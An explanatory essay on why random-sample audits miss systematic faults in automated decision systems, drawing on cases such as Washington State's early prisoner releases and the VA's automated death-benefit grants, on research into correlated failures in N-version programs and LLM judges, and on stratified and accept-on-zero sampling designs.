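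Let f be the share of cases with the trigger condition. A case drawn at random lacks the trigger with probability 1 − f, and the chance that all n cases in a sample lack it is

$$P(\text{fault missed})=(1-f)^n$$

With f = 0.5% and n = 200, this probability is 0.995^200, or 0.367. The auditor has a 37% chance of finding no wrong claims, a 37% chance of finding exactly one and a 26% chance of finding more.

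The same three figures hold for clerks who get 0.5% of claims wrong at random, but a clean sample is more misleading about the program. None of the claimants in the 200 correct files has foreign income, so the files contain no evidence about how the program handles it.

| Share of cases with the trigger | Chance that 200 random checks miss the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Wrong decisions in 10 million |
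|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.1% | 59 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 13.4% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.5% | 36.7% | 598 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 98.0% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

Rare triggers are often combinations of common features. If 5% of claimants have foreign income, 10% moved house during the year, and the two are unrelated, then 0.5% of claimants meet both conditions. A program with dozens of rules has many such combinations.

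Repeated sampling makes an auditor more likely to find a rare fault. With a fresh sample of 200 cases every month, the chance that a fault affecting 0.5% of cases goes undetected for a whole year is about six in a million. This holds only if the trigger is equally common all year and the checkers recognise a wrong decision. If the trigger occurs only in April, when benefit rates change, eleven of the twelve samples cannot reveal the fault.

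### One defect in the sample

Over 10 million decisions, the program makes 50,000 errors, all of the same kind. An auditor who reports an error rate of 0.5% is correct, and if the agency's limit is 1%, the program meets it. That limit would allow twice as many errors, whether they were scattered or all fell on people with foreign income.

An acceptance number above zero makes this worse. The plan (200, 5), for example, is reasonable for a 1% limit because it accepts work with a 1% error rate about 98% of the time. It accepts this program's work 99.9% of the time. In 63% of all samples, the inspector would find at least one claim with the fault and still accept the lot.

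That tolerance is sensible for the clerks' scattered mistakes, but a single wrong decision by the program may be the only visible sign of 49,999 others. An inspector who records only "one defective" leaves out the useful fact that the claimant had foreign income.

Setting the acceptance number to zero doesn't solve the problem by itself. The lot would fail 63% of the time, but if staff only correct the files they found and draw another 200, the new sample has about a 37% chance of containing no defects. Someone has to check whether the cause of each defect will recur, even when the number of defects is within the permitted limit.

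New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development missed a pattern of this kind in its complaints. It wrongly suspended winter energy payments to 16,720 pensioners and veterans because nobody had exempted the payment from a new annual check of claimants' circumstances. A staff member raised the problem on 30 April, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. More staff and clients raised it over the next three months, but the ministry treated their reports as individual concerns, and its senior leaders did not hear of the problem until 13 August.

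### The Washington State early releases

In July 2002, the Washington State Supreme Court ruled that the Department of Corrections must credit certain prisoners with "good time" earned in a county jail before sentencing. Good time is a sentence reduction for good behaviour, which state law generally limits to a third of the base sentence. Some prisoners also serve an enhancement, which is an extra term for reasons such as using a firearm, and they earn no good time on that part. The department reprogrammed its computer to follow the ruling, but the new program applied the credits in the wrong order.

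Two former federal prosecutors investigated for the governor, and Yarmuth Wilsdon's *Investigative Report* (2016), named after their law firm, sets out the arithmetic. Let B be the base sentence and g the good time from jail. The program subtracted g from B, allowed a third of what remained as further good time, and then credited g in full as well. The maximum reduction was therefore

$$\frac{B-g}{3}+g=\frac{B}{3}+\frac{2g}{3}$$

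The legal maximum is B/3, so a prisoner who earned every available day left prison too early by two-thirds of their good time from jail. In the investigators' example, someone with a base sentence of 1,490 days and 69 days of good time from jail gets out 46 days too soon. The error occurred when a prisoner had both an enhancement and good time from jail. Prisoners without an enhancement received correct dates because their base sentence continued when they moved from jail to prison.

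The department probably finished the faulty change by March 2003 but did not install the correction until 12 January 2016. Nobody there noticed the fault for its first ten years. In December 2012, the department told the father of a stabbing victim that it was about to release the attacker. He thought the date looked too early, calculated it by hand in minutes, and called the department.

The department's own checks could not have found the fault, because its staff had misunderstood the ruling and given the programmers the wrong formula. Anyone who calculated a date by hand used the same formula and got the same wrong answer. The department compared test cases with hand calculations when it moved to a new computer system in 2008, according to the Washington State Senate's *Investigation of Department of Corrections Early-Release Scandal* (2016), a report by the majority on its law and justice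 committee. The results matched, and the fault passed into the new system. The Washington State Department of Corrections announced an auditing and quality assurance system for sentence calculations only after the scandal broke, in its *Good Time Compliance Computation Q&A* (2015).

The Washington Governor's Office put the number of early releases at up to 3,200, about 3% of all releases in the period. A random sample of 200 releases would have included six of them on average, with only a 0.2% chance of including none. Sample size was not the problem, because checkers would almost certainly have seen an early release and, using the department's formula, would have passed it.

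The events after the father's call look much more like the trouble with acceptance numbers. A state lawyer advised the department to correct the attacker's date by hand and leave the other prisoners until someone had reprogrammed the system. Staff estimated that the work would take 36 hours, then postponed it 16 times. The head of the department at the time vaguely remembered hearing that one prisoner had got out early, and believed it was an isolated problem that staff had fixed. Even a statewide audit of good time from jail in 2013 didn't address the fault, which its six pages of instructions did not mention. Yet the department had a list of the 2,786 prisoners with mandatory or enhanced sentences, and only 23 to 31 of them were due for release in each of the next four months, so staff could have recalculated those dates by hand.

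The figure of 3,200 was a first estimate. When the department reviewed 1,530 potentially affected releases from the last four years, it found that 399 of the prisoners had not left early. The Senate report applies the same proportion to the whole period and estimates about 2,739 early releases. Those in the reviewed group left prison 59 days early on average, and one left nearly 600 days early. The report links two deaths to people who should still have been in prison.

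In 2019 the department found another fault in its sentence calculations, this one affecting people who returned to prison after breaking the terms of their supervision, as O'Sullivan and Brunner (2019) reported in *Corrections agency discovers sentence calculation problem*. The department had released at least a dozen people too early or too late and had as many as 3,500 cases to review.

### The same people each time

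When a fault occurs only under a particular condition, an average error rate of 0.5% means that one claimant in 200 gets a wrong decision every month until someone repairs the program, while the other 199 face no risk. The average can be misread as a small risk shared by all claimants.

In most real systems, errors are less neatly confined to particular conditions, but they can still be very uneven. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that checks chest X-rays for enlarged hearts. The model was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. An algorithm sorted the images into 15 groups of similar cases, without being told which features to use. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 61% to 92%, and sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the model caught, ranged from 10% to 98%. Groups based on recorded data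 such as age, race or the angle of the X-ray differed less, with accuracies of 80% to 94% and sensitivities of 39% to 60%.

The model's sensitivity was lowest in a group made up mainly of men with a high body mass index, where it missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts. Its accuracy in this group was still 89%, slightly above its overall accuracy, because few of these patients had an enlarged heart. An auditor who compared only error rates would have ranked this group among the safe groups.

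Part of the spread comes from the method, because the sorting algorithm used the model's own predictions and so tended to group images with similar scores. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the model called almost every image positive, including nearly all the healthy hearts. But the method does not explain all the differences, and the recorded data could not explain some of them. For example, two groups with similar known characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

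When many institutions use the same model, a person it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that all screened candidates through one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played a set of computer games, and the vendor reused their results for any further applications within 330 days. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

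Averages in the same data hid a racial disparity in some positions. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning level. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

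Someone unsuited to ten jobs should be rejected ten times, so repeated rejection does not prove repeated error. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, in which the firms' rejections overlapped about as much as chance predicts. But that experiment used invented applicants with equally appealing résumés, which removed much of the ordinary reason for employers to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any finding of "too much" agreement depends on the baseline. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than independent models would, even if neither influences the other.

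Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. The paper also simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewing its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% under independent random rankings. Some of those 20% may have been poor candidates.

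Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that a shared algorithm excludes more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. A candidate whom the first employer ranks second may well be the next employer's first choice. This argument is good where places are limited, but it doesn't carry over to benefits, tax or medical diagnosis, where wrongly refusing one person doesn't produce a correct approval for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in a single algorithm, because discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome depends on one ranking.

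### Finding everyone affected

An auditor would have to recheck every claim to fix the clerks' mistakes. Staff can fix the program's errors by correcting the rule, searching the records for foreign income and rerunning those claims.

In December 2015, once enough of the correction had been written, staff at the Washington State Department of Corrections ran a single query and found that the correction would change about 2,900 release dates. According to the department, its review of the 1,530 earlier releases settled every case. It found that 399 people had never owed time, 1,015 had left early but owed no more because their days in the community counted towards the sentence, and 116 were to be returned to confinement. New Zealand's ministry likewise paid everyone what it owed them.

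The search is this easy only if the records include the condition that triggers the fault. Staff could look up which prisoners had enhancements, but a hospital could not search its records for a group of X-ray patients if nobody knew what they had in common. Sometimes the records only narrow the search. For Carer's Allowance, British officials expect to review about eight cases for every carer whose debt they change.

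An agency can also know the cause of an error and still leave the people affected to correct it. The UK tax authority's software entered 52 weeks at the new state pension rate on pensioners' tax returns, instead of one week at the old rate and 51 at the new. This affected about 1.7 million people and typically cost them £5 each, according to IBTimes UK's *1.7 Million State Pensioners Affected By HMRC Error*. Everyone on the full new pension had their income overstated by the same £9.05, which ought to be simple to correct in bulk. But the authority offered no automatic refund, so pensioners had to spot the error and claim the money back themselves.

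Other harm cannot be repaired by the time anyone finds the cause. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system accused people of unemployment fraud in nearly 63,000 cases, about 70% of them wrongly, as Fast Company reported. The state announced nearly $21 million in refunds in 2017. By then, many of the accused had filed for bankruptcy and police had arrested some.

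## When the check has the same blind spot as the process

A random sample reveals only the errors that the checkers recognise. The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died of a service-related injury or illness. Since about 2020, a computer program has granted many claims for this benefit without human involvement. It extracts data from scanned forms and death certificates, applies fixed rules, sets the payment and produces the letter to the survivor. Staff handle the claims it can't grant. The department's Office of Inspector General examined a year of these automated grants and found legal or procedural faults in nearly all of them (*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*, 2026).

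The inspectors drew 160 decisions at random from about 8,100. They took half from claims where high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, because early tests suggested more mistakes there, and half from the rest. They then weighted the results to represent the whole year. They compared each decision with the statutes, the regulations and the department's manual.

| Fault | Decisions in the sample of 160 | Estimate for the year |
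|---|---|---|
| Evidence not listed as the rules require | 160 | 8,119 |
| No full explanation of the decision | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omits findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

The law requires the department to summarise the evidence it considered, but most decisions listed only the death certificate, although the evidence on file usually did support the grant. The nine payment errors included cases where the program accepted a cause of death unrelated to military service or did not verify that the claimant was eligible. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate (the 90% interval runs from 124 to 713 decisions), so VA OIG reports only that at least 2% of decisions had payment errors, costing at least $2.7 million.

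### Checking a program against its own rules

The department had been reviewing the program's decisions all along. Its Pension and Fiduciary Service wrote both the automation rules and the checklist for reviewing the results. For decisions made by staff, reviewers had to check whether the summary of evidence was complete and whether the claim had been properly researched. For automated decisions, they checked whether the program had misread data, departed from its requirements or wrongly granted a claim. The checklist for automated decisions did not cover the list of evidence, the explanation or the findings that the letter must include, so a reviewer could complete it correctly and still pass a decision that broke the law.

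In April 2020, an analyst reported through the department's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The service closed the report that month without taking action, on the grounds that the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the certificate. Four years later, the inspectors found the fault in every file they examined.

The department disputed parts of the review, saying that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. It also questioned how the inspectors had concluded that claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had sampled more of those claims but had drawn no such conclusion, and that the service's own quality staff had agreed with their error findings.

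The department argued that the checklists for staff are designed to find "human variance", which does not exist in an automated system. That is a fair reason to check automated decisions differently, but not to leave out legal requirements. The evidence was missing every time, so its absence was not variance. A reviewer who checked for the evidence would have needed only one file from each version of the software to see that it was missing.

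After the inspectors shared their findings in March 2025, the department also changed the standard by dropping the requirement for a full explanation from its manual, for both staff and the program. The 159 decisions without a full explanation broke the rule in force at the time, but identical decisions made after the change would not have. The legal duty to summarise the evidence remained, and 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 had errors similar to those in the original sample.

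The department agreed to revise the checklist and to consult its lawyers on what it had told Congress about the automation. VA OIG closed both recommendations on 8 July 2026. Its main recommendation, to make the automated decisions and letters comply with the law and the manual, was still open as of August.

Random sampling worked well here once the inspectors had a standard of correctness that did not come from the program's designers. If even 1.9% of the year's decisions had listed their evidence properly, a random sample of 160 would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. The sample included none, so the inspectors could estimate that at least 7,969 decisions were faulty. With the department's checklist, they would have found at most the nine payment errors in the same 160 files.

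### Random misses and blind spots

Let f be the share of decisions that are wrong, and d the probability that a checker recognises a wrong decision as wrong. The chance that a sample of n produces no reported error is

$$P(\text{nothing reported})=(1-fd)^n$$

With f = 1%, a perfect checker has a 5% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 299 files. If the checker misses half of all errors at random, as a tired human reviewer might, the chance rises to 22%. Doubling the sample to 598 files brings it back to 5%.

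Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of wrong decision, and the checker always recognises one and never the other. This checker also finds half of all errors and reports the same 0.5% error rate on average, but will never find the second kind, however large the sample. Checkers in Washington State had this blind spot because they recalculated release dates with the same wrong formula as the program.

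These two checkers produce similar reports. To tell the checkers apart, someone has to establish the correct answers in another way, or at least know how likely each checker is to fail on the same cases as the process. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of these shared failures in the 1980s, when they wanted programs to check one another.

### Why separate versions fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a part because the copies usually wear out at different times. If versions of a program also failed independently, two versions that are each wrong on one input in a thousand would both be wrong on the same input only once in a million.

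Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely, even when the teams never communicate. They imagined the population of programs that programmers might write to a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. θ(x) is near zero for an easy input and near one for an input that nearly all programmers would mishandle.

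Pick two programs at random. On a particular input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users send gives the overall chance that both fail. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so if p is the average failure rate, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, the probability would be p² alone. The extra term is zero only if θ is the same for every input, meaning all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

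They illustrated the point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. But they land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

In software the effect can be far larger. Suppose each version fails half the time on a hard 2% of inputs and never on the rest. Each version's average failure rate is 1%, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. But they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs, or 50 times as many.

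Suppose the second version checks the first, and someone investigates whenever the two disagree. Although the checker is right on 99% of all cases, it is right only half the time on hard inputs, where all of the first version's errors occur. It is therefore guaranteed to expose only half of those errors. When both versions are wrong, the check exposes the error only if their answers differ, which can't happen on a yes-or-no decision.

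How much a second or third version helps depends on how failures are distributed over the inputs. In every row of this table, each version has an average failure rate of 1%.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Two versions both fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
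| 1.25% | 80% | 0.80% | 1.12% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

Voting among three versions is no more reliable than using one version on hard inputs that half of all programmers would get wrong. If more than half would get them wrong, voting is less reliable than using one version, because the correct versions are usually outnumbered, and adding more versions raises the failure rate further.

Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and the average failure rate is 0.02%. Using five versions reduced failures by a factor of about a hundred, compared with more than a hundred thousand if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these distributions because nobody had yet measured a real one.

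### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The following year, Knight and Leveson measured this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult textbooks but not one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

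The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

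A shared teacher or classroom does not explain the result. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from Irvine failed 936 times. By chance, they would have had about two failures in common, but they had 325.

Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings that any competent person might have. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on test cases where the first program also failed.

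About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder, which is the idea behind θ. Alternatively, testing and compilers may remove careless, individual slips and leave behind shared misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, the errors that survive earlier checks in a mature system are the ones that a similar check is least likely to find.

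The experiment drew fierce criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found just one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

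Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than any of the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two programs can fail on the same input through quite different faults, as many of theirs did. One of the critics took part in a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which later reached the same conclusion, as reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

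The reply is convincing on the statistical point. All these experiments used students, so they left open whether experienced professionals would share fewer errors. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none, which suggests that they might not. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

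### AI systems that check AI systems

For decades, the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because writing a program several times was expensive. Language models have greatly reduced that cost, and people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Companies also use one model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

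Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that 71 models tended to choose the same wrong answers. They also examined 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. But buying a checker from a different company doesn't guarantee that its errors will differ. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. A buyer who replaces a weak checker with a stronger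 one may therefore get one that makes fewer errors but shares more of them with the system it checks.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, marking another model's answer correct whenever it matched the judge's own. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the judge answers 85 correctly. Both are right on 65 questions and both are wrong on ten, and on six of those ten they give the same wrong answer. The judge therefore passes 65 + 6 = 71 answers. The reported accuracy of 71% is close to the true 70% only because the six wrong answers that passed nearly cancel out the five correct answers that failed. An auditor who sees only the total can't tell that the judge passed six wrong answers.

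In the experiment, judges systematically overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against correct answers established independently of both.

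#### Judges of different designs

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether checkers with different designs have different blind spots. They compared two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer, with three language models that reason before they answer. All five graded the same material, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot conversations, and the researchers compared the grades with those of human raters.

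They then took each decision model's 84 most confident errors and checked how the three language models had graded the same items. For the decision model Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, and for the other, Perplexity's Decider, 86.5% did. If the errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 50% and 48%. These baselines are high because each language model often gave the same wrong grade to comparable items anyway.

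A language model auditing Jev's most confident mistakes would thus have flagged only one in 25 of them. The language models still repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors when they reasoned for longer, and more expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%.

The researchers also simulated a common arrangement in which the cheap decision model judges every case first and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. This saved money, since the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much. But with the three original language models, it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. Taking the middle verdict from several judges brought no clear improvement over the best one either. For Jev, the obstacle was mainly that it never passed on its confident errors, which the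 language models would seldom have corrected anyway. For the Decider, it was more that it was already the best judge on most of the material.

Some of these "errors" are debatable. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's most confident errors, and they disagreed among themselves on 62 of them. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Still, Rao and Callison-Burch found repeated errors on items where all the raters agreed, so disagreement among people can't explain all the errors.

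#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Such doubts apply less to legal questions with a documented answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, higher than 11 of them. This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because some of the models scored as low as 57.7%, and a vote among the strongest few might have done better. But weak voters alone can't explain the result, because the models averaged about 75%, and a majority of 15 such models with independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time.

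At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote gives the wrong answer when only one model is right and the others share a misconception.

The questions that nearly all the models missed also show that the answer key needs checking. Of the ten hardest, two depended on a document the models did not have, and one on a court ruling issued after their training. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", despite several rounds of expert review. When many systems agree with each other but not with the key, it is worth checking the key before concluding that they share a blind spot.

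### What diversity still buys

A second version can be valuable without being independent. In the missile experiment, single programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and groups of three that voted failed on about 40, according to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. These are large improvements, but an engineer who assumed independence would have predicted much larger ones.

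Raising an alarm when two versions disagree can work where voting doesn't. Swedish railways around Gothenburg ran two programs for signals and points, and if their results differed, the signals turned red. Such an alarm fails only when both programs make the same error. In the example with a 50% failure rate on the hard inputs, voting among three versions didn't help, but comparing two would expose at least half of the first version's errors. But someone has to resolve the disagreements, which arise in at least 1% of cases, and in half of those the first version was right.

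Having a lawyer check only the Colombian law questions on which the 15 models disagreed would miss few errors but take a lot of work. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so at least 95% of their unanimous answers were correct. A lawyer who trusted those answers would still have to settle the other 205 questions, two-thirds of the total.

The choice of versions to combine also matters. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes versions picked at random, but they noted that two particular versions can fail on entirely separate inputs, which is better than if they failed independently. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways in which copies could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. Benchmarks often give every language model the same questions, so a buyer can count how often two models fail together before pairing them. Errors in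 the answer key would distort this count, and it covers only the kinds of question in the benchmark.

Writing different versions of a program does not protect against an error in the instructions they share. Knight and Leveson gave their students a specification that an earlier experiment had already helped to correct, so that misleading instructions would not explain the common failures. Most organisations do not test their instructions this way first. If Washington State had hired 27 teams of programmers and given them all the state's formula for good time, all 27 programs could have calculated the same release dates, and the same prisoners could have been released too early.

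## Sampling designs that can catch systematic errors

Plain random sampling works best for common faults, which show up in the first few checks if the checkers can recognise them. If a program mishandles a fifth of its cases, 14 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one mishandled case.

Defenders of sampling also point out that a random sample can measure errors that no automated check recognises, provided the checkers have the ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the process. Some algorithms help people find and repair wrong labels in datasets, but Klie and colleagues prefer random sampling for estimating how many there are, because an algorithm's selection may be biased. The algorithm's count leaves out any kind of error it can't recognise, whereas a random sample includes each kind in proportion to how often it occurs.

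Neither argument helps much with a fault that affects one case in a thousand. An auditor who wants to catch rarer faults has to choose the cases differently, learn more from each error, or ask a question whose answer rare faults can't affect.

### Sampling by suspected trigger

Suppose again that 0.5% of claims include foreign income and that the program gets all of those wrong. A random sample of 60 from all claims has only a 26% chance of including even one. An auditor who suspects that foreign income causes trouble can use stratified sampling instead:

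1. List the features that might trip the program, such as foreign income, a recent move or a change in benefit rates.
2. Use the records to divide the claims into groups, or strata, by those features.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, and another from the claims with none of the features.
4. Judge each group by its own sample.

In the foreign-income group, the first file checked reveals the fault. The advantage remains large even if the program gets only some of these claims wrong. The table assumes that the program makes no errors outside this group.

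| Share of foreign-income claims decided wrongly | Chance that 60 claims from the whole include an error | Chance that 60 claims from the group include an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 100% |
| 20% | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 45% |

An auditor drawing from all claims would need to check about 12,000 of them to have the 95% chance in the third row. That is 200 times as many as when drawing only from the group, because the group makes up one two-hundredth of all claims.

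An auditor who also wants the overall error rate has to weight each group by its share of all claims. If W is a group's share and p̂ is the error rate in its sample, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{overall}}=\sum_{\text{groups}}W\,\hat{p}$$

Say the auditor finds that all 60 foreign-income claims are wrong, along with two of 240 other claims. Pooling the 300 files gives an error rate of 21%. Weighting each group by its share of all claims gives 0.005 × 100% + 0.995 × 0.83%, or about 1.3%. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), financial auditors may project a stratum's results only to that stratum. The Veterans Affairs inspectors weighted their results for the same reason.

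A proportional sample can leave small groups almost unexamined. *VeeReview* (2026) examines pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) written by AI coding agents. A proportional 10% sample of its 33,596 pull requests would have included only 46 from Claude Code, too few for much analysis of that agent. Prove AI, which makes tools for auditing AI systems, gives the example of a firm that checks 200 of 40,000 invoices. The overall rate is 0.5%, but the firm could be checking 20% of invoices above $50,000 and only about 0.05% of small ones, which vary most in layout between suppliers and are easiest for software to misread.

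Stratification can't help with a trigger that nobody suspects or that isn't in the records, as with some groups in the chest X-ray study. Covering combinations of features also takes many checks. Twenty suspect features form 190 pairs, and taking 60 cases from each pair would require 11,400 checks. The sample from the remaining claims can catch some unsuspected triggers, but it misses rare ones as often as any other random sample does.

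### Letting each defect start a search

In 1986, the US Department of Defense removed acceptable defect rates from its specifications and began to require a sample with no defects before accepting a lot outright. The Army quality specialists Liuzza and Pap explained the change in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* (1999). They wrote that when a plan permitted two defects, suppliers and buyers stopped worrying once a lot had passed. They also noted that few employees would tolerate one error in every 100 payslips over a career.

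Liuzza and Pap did not treat a defect-free sample as proof that the lot had no defects. The department was aiming for between 1 and 100 defects per million, and ruling out even 100 per million takes about 30,000 defect-free checks. The zero limit was meant to make every defect lead to action. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, the standard the department wrote for this policy, a contractor who finds a critical defect must stop delivering the defective units, notify the government, identify and correct the cause, and screen all available units.

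An office that uses automated decisions could follow the same approach:

1. Draw a random sample and compare each decision with the ground truth.
2. When a decision is wrong, run the process again on the same case. If the error disappears, chance played some part in it.
3. If the error returns, list the unusual features of the case and pull ten more cases with each feature.
4. When one of these groups turns out to be mostly wrong, find the faulty rule, search the records for every case with that feature, and redo them.
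5. Release the lot only after finding the cause.

Ten cases that share a feature are usually enough to identify it as a trigger that always causes an error, because all ten will be wrong. If the feature is irrelevant and 1% of decisions are wrong anyway, there is only a 0.4% chance that two or more of the ten will be wrong.

Financial auditors already have rules of this kind. IAASA's standard requires them to investigate the nature and cause of every error in a sample. If many errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, auditors may identify every item with that feature and extend the audit to those items. They may dismiss an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has given them a high degree of certainty that it does not affect the rest of the population. The head of Washington's corrections department assumed, without such certainty, that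 one early release was an isolated problem. US federal regulations (eCFR) place a similar duty on drug manufacturers, whose investigation of a failed batch must extend to other batches and products that may be associated with the failure.

Organisations that rank errors only by size can miss the smaller systematic ones. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into underpayment of State Pension* found that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions concentrated on the largest causes of fraud and error, and so missed earlier chances to find that it was underpaying pensioners. The department had no way to review individual errors or complaints for a systemic cause. Its quality checks focused on changes to case details, such as a new address, instead of whether the whole payment was right.

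The department later followed this design more closely when handling a different fault. In 2022 it noticed some pensions that seemed too low because the records lacked credits for years spent raising children, according to DWP's *Home Responsibilities Protection (HRP) State Pension underpayments*. It investigated and found the same gap in other people's records. The gap arose because many child benefit forms from before 2000 did not include a National Insurance number, according to Pensions Age's *DWP identifies over 12,000 state pension HRP underpayments*. Between January 2024 and March 2025 the search found 12,379 underpayments, worth about £104 million. It took a lot of work, including 370,018 letters from the tax authority and about 53,000 applications.

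Searching for causes reveals more from the first defect found, but it does not make that defect easier to find. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 will still usually escape a sample of a few hundred. The method also wastes effort on random errors. If careful clerks get 1% of claims wrong, a sample of 299 files would start about three investigations, most of which would find only an isolated mistake, such as a misread date.

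### Risk-limiting election audits

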